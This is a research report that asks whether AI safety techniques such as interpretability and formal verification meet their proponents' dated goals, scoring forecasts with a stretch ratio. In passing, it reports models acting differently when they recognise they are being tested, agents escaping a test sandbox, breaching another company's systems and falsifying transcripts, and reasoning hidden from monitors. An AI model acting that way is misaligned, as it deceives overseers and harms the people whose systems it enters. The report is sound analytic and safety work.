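# Do safety techniques without commercial payoff arrive later than their proponents predicted?

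## What does it mean for a safety technique to be late?

Much AI safety research aims to develop safety techniques, which are methods for understanding, checking, overseeing or hardening AI systems to keep them from doing harm. The people who work on these techniques have often said publicly when they hope or expect to have them. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave itself four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed by 2027 to detect most problems in a model by examining its internals. Other forecasters have predicted when AI systems will reach particular capabilities, as measured by tasks and benchmarks.

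Capabilities earn money for the companies that develop them, and many safety techniques do not. That makes it natural to suspect that the unprofitable techniques will arrive late. The suspicion contains three separate claims:

- The lateness claim: safety techniques without commercial payoff miss the dates that their proponents gave.
- The comparison claim: they miss those dates by more, or more often, than forecasts of capabilities do.
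- The revenue claim: the missing revenue is what delays them.

The lateness claim could be true even if the other two are false, because technology forecasts in general have a poor record. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) cites a study by Fye and coworkers in which about 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with only 14% of longer-range forecasts. The comparison claim could be true for reasons unrelated to money, since safety problems may be harder or the people estimating them more hopeful. Testing the revenue claim requires comparing safety techniques that customers pay for with safety techniques that nobody pays for.

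### The techniques and who pays for them

Four families of technique matter most for these questions. All four appear in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

Interpretability is the attempt to explain what happens inside a neural network in terms people can understand. Some developers use it to supplement their tests of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), though Bengio and colleagues find it unclear whether the newer methods beat simpler ones.

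Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Engineers have done this for some conventional software, but current methods cannot give strong assurances about how a frontier model will behave.

Scalable oversight methods let people judge AI work that they could not judge unaided. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other in front of a less capable judge.

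Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail. Models still do badly at this. Participants in one large competition found over 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in production.

Commercial payoff is the revenue that a technique brings its developer, and it comes in three grades. In the highest grade, customers buy the technique itself. Amodei described something close to this when he wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially, especially in industries that particularly value explanations of decisions. In the middle grade, a developer needs the technique to sell something else. Amodei's example is mortgage assessment, where the law requires explainable decisions and so rules out models that nobody can explain. Protecting AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) from hijacking probably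 belongs in this grade too, because Bengio and colleagues count security worries among the main obstacles to businesses adopting agents. In the lowest grade, the technique brings in no revenue, either directly or by helping to sell other products.

The grade of payoff applies to a particular use of a technique, so one field can span several grades. Jan Leike, then co-leader of OpenAI's superalignment team, described such a split in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). OpenAI once had a single team for alignment, the work of making AI systems follow human intentions. After ChatGPT became a big product, aligning current models moved to other teams and grew to involve probably more than a hundred people. Leike's team kept the research on "a problem that we don't have yet". If the revenue claim is right, lateness should increase as the grade of payoff falls, even within one field.

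### Forecasts, targets, pledges and milestones

A dated claim is any public statement that ties a result to a time, but such claims commit their makers to different things. The OTexts textbook section *Forecasting, planning and goals* defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as the available information allows, and goals as what one would like to happen. Businesses often confuse the two, and readers of safety roadmaps can easily do the same.

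Amodei's essay contains both a forecast and a target. The forecast is a strong bet that interpretability will become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, which means between 2030 and 2035. The target is Anthropic's goal for 2027, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". The two results are similar, but the target falls years earlier, so Anthropic could miss it and Amodei's forecast could still come true.

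A target can differ from a forecast because people choose targets partly for reasons other than likelihood. Leike told Filan that OpenAI picked four years because the goal should be ambitious, feel achievable, and still be of use if AI progress turned out very fast. Only one of those reasons concerns how long the work would take. OpenAI also wrote that it was "not guaranteed to succeed". A researcher who privately gives a target a 30% chance and then misses it has not made a mistaken prediction, and nobody can tell whether the researcher's judgement was off without stated odds on many targets. A missed target is still some evidence of lateness, since "feels achievable" is a loose forecast and OpenAI called itself optimistic, but it is weaker evidence than a failed forecast.

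A company can break a pledge of resources long before the target it accompanies falls due. Alongside its target, OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be spent over four years. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received that allocation. When a pledge is broken, a missed target reveals little about how long the research would have taken with the promised resources. The broken pledge may be more informative than the missed target about the revenue claim, however, because it concerns how a company allocates scarce resources.

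A programme milestone is a checkpoint that a funder attaches to a project. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, planned one phase of its Safeguarded AI programme to run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA asked applicants to propose technical milestones, and the winning team would report against them. Such milestones are usually easier to check than a laboratory's public goals, because someone has to put in writing what the money is for.

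### When a technique counts as delivered

A technique can exist for years before anyone can rely on it, so a delivery date means little until one says what was delivered. Four delivery stages cover most cases:

1. Shown on a small case: researchers have made the technique work on a toy problem or a small model.
2. Working on a leading model: it gives useful results on a frontier model of its day.
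3. Used in production: a developer runs it routinely while building or operating a product.
4. Reliable enough to depend on: a developer or regulator could rest a serious decision on it, such as whether to release a model.

This is a coarser version of a scale that engineers already use. NASA grades technologies on nine readiness levels, from the observation of basic principles to a system proven in its operating environment. *RAIL* (2026), a paper on classifying the readiness of AI systems, describes several adaptations of that scale to AI, one of which allows for "switchbacks", where a technology drops back to an earlier level. Safety techniques need the same allowance, because a defence that works on one model may fail on its successor.

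NASA's top level corresponds roughly to use in production. Safety needs a stage beyond that because a safeguard can run in production for a long time while attackers keep getting past it. Bengio and colleagues call adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, "a standard but flawed defense". The best-known targets are set at this last stage. Amodei's includes the word "reliably", and OpenAI specified that solving its problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. A good result on a small model, or even on a large one, does not meet either target.

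A safety technique may be late to enter production for reasons that have nothing to do with research. Bengio and colleagues judge the science of keeping child abuse imagery out of AI systems comparatively mature, and say the bottlenecks are standardisation and adoption. They also say that researchers had known for years how to mitigate some of the past year's prominent incidents, and that market incentives alone were not enough to prevent them. If a lack of revenue delays safety techniques, it may do so mostly at this step, after the inventors have finished on time.

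### Measuring lateness

The stretch ratio compares the time a technique took with the time its proponents said it would take:

$$\text{stretch ratio} = \frac{\text{delivery date} - \text{forecast date}}{\text{due date} - \text{forecast date}}$$

We can measure lateness by dividing the time a technique took to arrive by the predicted time. If a researcher forecast in 2020 that a technique would arrive in 2024, and it arrived in 2026, the ratio would be 6/4, or 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the technique arrived on time, and anything below 1 means it was early. The ratio is fairer than a count of years because a two-year delay is a large error in a four-year forecast but a small one in a twenty-year forecast (22/20, or 1.1). It also works for targets, counting from the date they were announced, though there are limits to what a missed target proves.

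Whether a technique counts as late can depend on which stage is treated as delivery. Suppose the invented technique worked on a small case in 2022, on a leading model in 2024 and in production in 2026, but nobody can depend on it yet. Its ratio is 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 for the first three stages and still unknown for the last, so a supporter and a critic could quote different figures and both be correct. The honest choice is the stage the original claim described. If the claim gave a range of dates, it makes sense to calculate the ratio for both ends. If Amodei's diagnostic tool arrived in 2033, the ratio would be 1.6 against the five-year end of the forecast and 0.8 against the ten-year end, and the forecast as stated would have come true.

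If a technique has not been delivered, its ratio is calculated using today's date, which gives a lower bound. If the hypothetical technique had still not arrived in 2028, its ratio would be at least 2. The bound is much less informative when the deadline has not passed. OpenAI gave itself 48 months from July 2023, and 41 of them had passed by December 2026, so the ratio for its target is at least about 0.85. That is consistent with early, on-time or late delivery.

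Statisticians use the term "censored" for cases like these, where the technique has not yet arrived. Dropping them makes the record look better than it is, because only the techniques that did arrive are left. A median can still be calculated when some cases are censored. If five techniques have ratios of 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, more than 2 and more than 3, the median is 1.5 whatever the last two turn out to be.

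Cancelled and redirected programmes are even harder to score. The phase of Safeguarded AI due to start in 2026 never began. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists it as cancelled, along with the £18 million planned for a non-profit organisation to do the machine learning side of the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities the money was meant to develop now seemed likely to appear anyway. ARIA turned to a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance. Scoring this as a failure would penalise a funder for responding to new evidence, but leaving it out would hide that the planned work did not happen. Such cases are best listed separately, with the reason for the change.

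The stretch ratio measures lateness only against the calendar, but Dalrymple's explanation shows that a safety technique can also be late relative to AI capabilities. Leike told Filan that the team should be mostly done with its main tool, an AI system able to do alignment research, after three years, "assuming the capabilities are there". If capabilities came slowly, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. Amodei likewise described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. A technique can therefore arrive on its predicted date but too late for the models that needed it, or after that date but still in time.

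### Which dated claims can anyone score?

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to learn from old forecasts how well people predict things ten or more years away, but concluded that the forecasts teach very little. Many were too vague to judge. A 1972 forecast that the carbon dioxide concentration would be 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, but checking a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 requires deciding what "reliable" means. Anthropic's goal for 2027 has the same weakness, since people may disagree about "reliably", about "most" and about what counts as a problem. Even "by 2027" could mean the first day of that year or the last.

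Other obstacles that Muehlhauser lists also apply here. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge, since being right half the time is a poor result for someone who claimed 90% confidence but a fine one for someone who claimed 50%. There was also usually no simple baseline to show how hard the forecasts were. Forecasters can often predict a benchmark score by extending a past trend, but they have no such trend when predicting the first reliable method of its kind. If capability forecasts have a better record than safety forecasts, it might be because their questions were easier.

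The roadmaps that people remember are also a biased sample of the dated claims safety researchers have made. A roadmap tends to become well known because it was bold or because a famous laboratory published it, and bold dates are the most likely to slip. Modest plans that researchers completed on schedule attract little notice, and vague claims drop out because nobody can score them. The remaining cases can show that particular dates passed without the promised result, but we cannot use them to estimate a failure rate for safety research as a whole. Safety dates also mostly come from people describing their own projects, who are prone to the planning fallacy (the habit of underestimating how long one's own work will take), while many capability forecasts come from outsiders.

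A complete register of dated claims would solve much of this, but there seems to be none for safety techniques. Several registers cover capabilities and AI in general. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The AI Prophecy Index (2025) records predictions by named people. A yearly survey, described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, covers benchmarks, revenues and public opinion. A standing panel of experts does cover risk, but the questions reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) are about catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions, not about when a safety technique will work.

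The nearest substitutes are a few questions on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. One of them, *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), covered a list of research problems that the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda published in December 2022. The answer was 29 of the 200, or about 14%. Only a handful of traders took part, and a problem counted as solved if the list showed any existing work on it, which is a low bar. Another question, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful...*, is whether anyone will have found a pattern of thought inside a language model that researchers in 2006 would not have recognised. It is due to be settled within weeks, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky will decide the answer using his own judgement.

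## Has interpretability kept to its timetable?

The best-known deadline in interpretability, Anthropic's goal for 2027, has not passed yet. For most of its history, the field aimed, with no set date, to take a trained neural network apart and explain every piece of it. By December 2026 the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both moved away from that aim, while cruder tools for reading a model's internals had come into regular use. Whether interpretability is late therefore depends a good deal on which of these results one thinks its proponents promised.

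### The plan to reverse-engineer networks

A neural network is made of many small units called neurons, each of which produces a number when the network processes an input. An activation is the list of these numbers at one point in the network. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work backwards from activations and the connections between neurons to the procedure the network has learned, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a finished program. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the job into splitting the network into components, describing what each one does, and checking the descriptions.

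The obvious components are the neurons, which at first looked promising. Amodei recounts that researchers studying vision models between 2014 and 2020 found neurons that responded to cars and others that responded to wheels. They could also see how the two were connected, since the car neuron responded to wheels below the body of the car. A feature is a concept that a network represents, and a circuit is a group of connected features that carries out a computation. Amodei gives the example of a language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

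Most neurons in language models turned out to respond to many unrelated words and ideas. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations. For instance, two neurons can hold three concepts whose directions lie 120 degrees apart. Because the directions aren't perpendicular, each concept interferes slightly with the other two, but this does little harm if the three rarely occur together. Someone who looks at either neuron alone will see it respond to more than one concept.

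The sparse autoencoder was supposed to undo the jumble. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. An encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $f$ of feature strengths, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one candidate feature. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to minimise a loss with two parts:

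$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature strengths, which discourages using many features at once. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If $\lambda$ is zero, the autoencoder can copy the activation perfectly with a list of features as unreadable as the original. If it is very large, the list is short but omits much of the information.

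Researchers hoped that, somewhere in between, the few active features would be the concepts the model really uses. But a low loss means only that the autoencoder can rebuild activations from a few features, not that those features are the model's concepts, and this caused much of the later trouble.

### From early hopes to dated claims

The researcher most associated with the plan is Chris Olah, who worked on it at Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. According to Evan Hubinger's 2019 summary of his views on AI safety, Olah expected very simple models to be easy to understand, somewhat stronger ones to be confusing, and still stronger ones to become clear again because they learn crisper concepts, until at some point the concepts may become foreign to people. In 2020 Olah, Nick Cammarata and others published *Zoom In*, which made three claims they called speculative: networks are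 made of features, features connect into circuits, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. These claims describe networks and came without due dates, so they have no stretch ratio.

Olah also gave no dates in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* in July 2024. He wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important open problem. Autoencoders had since made enough headway that he listed five further hurdles, including features that autoencoders miss and features spread across several layers of a network.

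The first forecasts precise enough to score came from a critic, the MIT researcher Stephen Casper. On 5 May 2024, Casper listed ten things that Anthropic's next autoencoder paper might do and gave each a probability. Three were demonstrations that Casper thought likely, such as having people look at the inputs that activate a feature and judge whether they seem coherent (99%). The other seven were closer to practical use, such as finding and fixing a harmful behaviour, or flagging unusual inputs without further training. Casper gave none of these more than 25%.

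The paper appeared about two weeks later, and Casper judged that it had done the first three things and none of the other seven. The ten probabilities add up to 3.74 expected successes, so the paper fell 0.74 short. In *EIS XIII* (2024) Casper praised its "brilliant experiments" but began to worry that "safety washing" might explain Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. The score alone is too weak to support that worry, because Casper's own numbers gave about a 43% chance of three or fewer successes if the ten outcomes are treated as independent. The paper's successes were all demonstrations, which matters more for lateness than how many there were.

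A more demanding Manifold question, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, gave the whole field another year, until 26 May 2025, to reach eight of the ten on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved to "no". However, an outsider had set this threshold, and no proponent had promised to meet it.

The two dated claims from a proponent are both in Amodei's essay, the company goal for 2027 and the five-to-ten-year bet. The bet was about a tool Amodei called an "MRI for AI", a brain scan that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), as well as the model's general strengths and weaknesses. Amodei based the bet on the field's "current trajectory".

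The earlier date seems to be based more on when such a tool would be needed. Amodei thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and worried that interpretability might not have five to ten years to mature. Anthropic was putting more effort into the field, and he urged other companies, academics and governments to do the same. The 2027 goal is also less ambitious than the full scan.

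Outsiders had been much less hopeful. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed researchers in late 2023 and asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only about 20% gave this better than even odds. The question differs somewhat from Amodei's, because a developer might detect most problems in a model without being able to tell a user why it rejected a loan application. Still, the survey is evidence that not everybody expected interpretability to be quick.

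### What the autoencoders delivered

Autoencoders did scale up, and by the middle of 2024 they had reached the second delivery stage, working on a leading model. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would mean Anthropic had found at most about 3% of them. That percentage is very rough, partly because researchers choose the length of the feature list before training begins. Some of the features clearly affected the model's behavior. When Anthropic turned up the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

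Finding an unknown flaw in a model is harder than finding a known concept, such as a bridge. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a problem in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. According to the full account by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), three of the four teams found the flaw, but they could also search the model's training data. The fourth team, which failed, could only send the model prompts. The exercise was encouraging, but it does not isolate how much looking inside the model contributed.

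Meanwhile, people were finding out how much the autoencoders lost. In July 2024, Bushnaq (2024) wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a language model's activations at a single layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that it is hard to properly convert the drop in performance into computing power, but that the basic complaint seemed true. Studying a circuit would require several such replacements at once, because a circuit runs through several layers.

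An imperfect copy might still be useful, and in March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tried them on prompts unlike those in the training set. They hoped that a classifier built from a few meaningful features would handle unfamiliar prompts better, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. They compared it with a linear probe, which takes one weighted sum of the raw activation and uses no autoencoder.

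The linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A classifier that used about 20 features fitted them well but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, where the features were supposed to help. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues concluded that linear probes work very well and take little compute, and that their team should give fundamental work on autoencoders a lower priority.

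One task is limited evidence, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using more than 100 datasets under difficult conditions such as scarce examples and wrong labels. Autoencoders beat simple methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simple methods did not reliably improve the set's overall performance. The two groups shared members, including Nanda, so the second result is not fully independent of the first.

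Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) examined the gap in the loss function more directly in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders reconstructed most of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of those features. Autoencoders may do better on real models, but the experiment shows that a good reconstruction score is compatible with mostly wrong features.

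Google DeepMind's team still regards autoencoders as a strong tool for discovery, when a researcher does not yet know what to look for. Autoencoders have helped researchers find a hidden goal in a model and show that models can plan ahead and can represent whether they know facts about a person. When the researcher does know what to look for, collecting examples of it and training a probe works better.

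### Two teams change direction

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and found that most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, which involved large models acting over many steps. Features spread across layers had been on Olah's list of problems 17 months earlier and were still a problem, as was the error in the autoencoders' reconstructions, which showed "no signs of going away". Models also partly compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes it hard to learn what the part was doing.

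The team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity in autoencoders, and later judged that it would have learned far more by trying them on concrete tasks. It now picks a task first and starts with the simplest method that might work. It takes Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example to follow. In tests before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Jack Lindsey's team identified a direction in the activations that corresponded to the model's awareness of being tested and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

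Researchers found that direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better. This was a success for interpretability, on a leading model and in time for a release, but the method was so simple that it hardly needed the work on features and circuits.

In his introduction to an interview with Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". The Google DeepMind team is less pessimistic in its statement, saying that it cannot rule out achieving ambitious goals with more time and investment, and that it regards reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

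One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought that even this gave up too much. The commenter argued that important breakthroughs come from open-ended curiosity, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin choosing only projects expected to be useful within ten years. The team answers that researchers already do too much work out of pure curiosity because they like it, though some of the field should carry on with it. Another commenter, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of research problems in AI safety, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

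Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term agenda to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. Over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research on how models think at coarser levels of description.

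Lindsey concedes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but the first reasons Lindsey gives for changing plans are about more immediate needs. Anthropic needs to explain why its models have sometimes misbehaved, including cyberattacks on real people and systems. It also expects that reading what a model writes will become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The long-term plan was therefore set aside partly because it was slow and partly because short-term uses had become urgent, and the second reason is not evidence that the plan would have failed.

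### Tools that turn activations into text

The most promising newer tools describe activations in sentences instead of listing their components. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) take two copies of the model they want to study and train one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Like a sparse autoencoder, the pair passes an activation through a bottleneck and reconstructs it, but here the bottleneck is text that anyone can read.

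Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. On a benchmark where automated agents must find what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed without seeing the training data. This goes beyond the 2025 exercise, in which every successful team could search that data.

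The training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so it doesn't guarantee that the sentences are true. The sparse autoencoder had the same kind of gap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions nevertheless became more informative during training in all three models they measured, and they checked their main findings with other methods. The lack of a guarantee is workable for an audit, where a false lead takes up some of an investigator's time, but it is more worrying for an automatic alarm, where nobody may be checking.

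The Jacobian lens, an alternative that takes less compute, estimates how small changes in an activation would alter the model's later output. It averages these estimates over many positions in a text and uses the result to identify the concepts represented in the activation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards the noisiest estimates and more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. They present this result as preliminary.

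According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, though these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. By this report's definitions, interpretability has reached the third delivery stage at one company and has not reached the fourth.

Other companies may be further behind. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched the two long reports on the breach, one by OpenAI and one by the evaluation group METR, and found no mention of interpretability. The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale,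 and could not rule out better forgeries that it had missed.

This is limited evidence. METR could not query the main model involved, so it could not examine the model's internals, and OpenAI says its ordinary monitoring of written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach if it had been switched on. Still, people want interpretability for cases like this one, and as far as the reports show, nobody used it.

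### Were the neurons readable all along?

While the two large teams were scaling back their goals, Cammarata, one of the field's founders, argued that the original plan had been abandoned too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that superposition was largely a misdiagnosis. He had helped find the circuit in *Zoom In* that introduced the idea, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and he now thinks that he and Olah misread it.

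Reported figures for how many neurons can be explained have risen since 2023. In a study by Anthropic that year of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for readability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI the same year could explain about 1.7% of neurons on its most generous measure. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a much larger and more recent model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. About 7% more have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of things often started with one concept and added related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

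Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image model used in much of the early work, with architectural improvements that engineers had since adopted for other reasons. With the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. That would fit the part of Olah's curve in which better models become clearer again, and it would mean that the field lost years to a scientific mistake. Money would have little to do with that delay, although it may affect what happens next. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring or working with Goodfire, the start-up where Cammarata is based.

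The estimates are less firm than they look because they depend on how weak a response one counts and on what one regards as a single job, as Cammarata discusses at length. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the more serious difficulty that safety researchers want to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen before. It would be useful to know whether the neat descriptions remain accurate on jailbreaks, nonsense or patterns that the model has to learn in context, and whether they predict its behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Labelling nearly every neuron also would not necessarily reveal a model's problems, since a plan to deceive could involve thousands of neurons that each do something ordinary.

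### How the claims score

The dated claims sort out as follows.

| Claim or question | Made | Due | Stage needed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper's ten possible results for one paper | May 2024 | May 2024 | Mixed | Three happened, against 3.74 expected |
| Eight of those ten within a year (Manifold) | May 2024 | May 2025 | Working on a leading model | Not met |
| Detect most model problems reliably (Amodei's goal) | April 2025 | 2027 | Reliable enough to depend on | Not due |
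| Work that helps safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey) | December 2026 | June 2027 to June 2028 | Used in production | Not due |
| Users can know the true reasons for choices (Grace and colleagues) | Late 2023 | 2028 | Reliable enough to depend on | Not due; most respondents doubted it |
| "MRI for AI" (Amodei's bet) | April 2025 | 2030 to 2035 | Reliable enough to depend on | Not due |

No proponent's dated claim in this table has failed, because none has come due yet. The only two entries whose dates have passed are a critic's forecasts and a prediction market question.

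Anthropic will almost certainly miss its 2027 goal if "by 2027" means by the first day of the year. About 95% of the time has gone, and Anthropic would have four weeks to turn tools that it does not yet trust as a main defence into reliable ones. If the phrase covers the whole of 2027, about 60% of the time has gone and the outcome is open. The team's shift towards detecting problems probably helps, since one can detect most problems in a model without a full account of how it works.

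It will be hard to agree on whether interpretability can find "most model problems", because nobody knows how many problems a real model has. Researchers can plant flaws and count how many an auditor finds, but a method can do well on planted flaws and badly on natural ones. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it explicitly thinks that it should lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every strategic lie.

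The plan to reverse-engineer whole networks had no deadline, so it was never late, and it belongs on the separate list of redirected programmes. Google DeepMind changed direction because progress was slow and there were better opportunities elsewhere. Anthropic did so because the task was difficult and there was a growing need for tools that work on current models. The plan has, however, fallen behind AI itself, which is the race that Amodei described. Models now run long tasks with little supervision, and their developers still cannot fully explain how any of them works.

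## Has formal verification delivered guarantees for AI systems?

A test can reveal that an AI system misbehaves, but passing one proves little about the inputs that nobody tried. Formal verification is supposed to cover every case that a written specification describes. People who talk about verifying AI usually have one of these goals in mind:

- proving a property of a neural network, for example that tiny changes to a photograph never alter the label the network gives it
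- proving that an AI system's actions are safe, judged against a mathematical model of its surroundings
- using AI to prove that ordinary software is correct, which leaves a hostile person or AI with fewer flaws to exploit

Proving that an AI system's actions are safe comes closest to what most people would call a guarantee of safe AI, and researchers have made the least progress on it.

### Proving a property of a neural network

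The usual property is local robustness. Take an image $x_0$ that a network correctly puts in class $c$. The network is robust around that image if it puts every sufficiently similar image in the same class:

$$\lVert x - x_0 \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f_c(x) > f_j(x) \text{ for every } j \neq c$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is the network's score for class $j$, and the distance on the left is the largest change to any single value in the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and $\varepsilon$ is one step, an attacker may raise or lower any of the values by one step, in any combination. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so nobody could test all the combinations.

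The simplest method of proof pushes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b)$, where $a$ lies in $[0.4, 0.6]$ and $b$ in $[0.1, 0.3]$. The smallest value of $2a - b$ comes from the smallest $a$ and the largest $b$, and the largest value from the reverse:

$$2(0.4) - 0.3 = 0.5, \qquad 2(0.6) - 0.1 = 1.1$$

Both numbers are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged and the neuron's output lies in $[0.5, 1.1]$. Repeating this for every neuron gives a range for each final score. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the property holds.

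Ranges are quick to compute, but they don't record how values are related. Suppose a later neuron subtracts $2a$ from the output above. The true result, $-b$, always lies between $-0.3$ and $-0.1$. The range method treats that output and $2a$ as independent and gives $-0.7$ to $0.3$, so it can't prove that the result is negative. In a deep network, this overestimate can grow until the ranges are useless.

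An exact method has to consider which of two modes each ReLU can be in. A ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, and both modes are linear. In the example above, the input is always positive, so only one mode is possible. If the range had run from $-0.2$ to $0.4$, a verifier would have had to check both. With $n$ neurons that could be in either mode, there can be $2^n$ combinations, each a separate linear problem. For 300 neurons, that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case.

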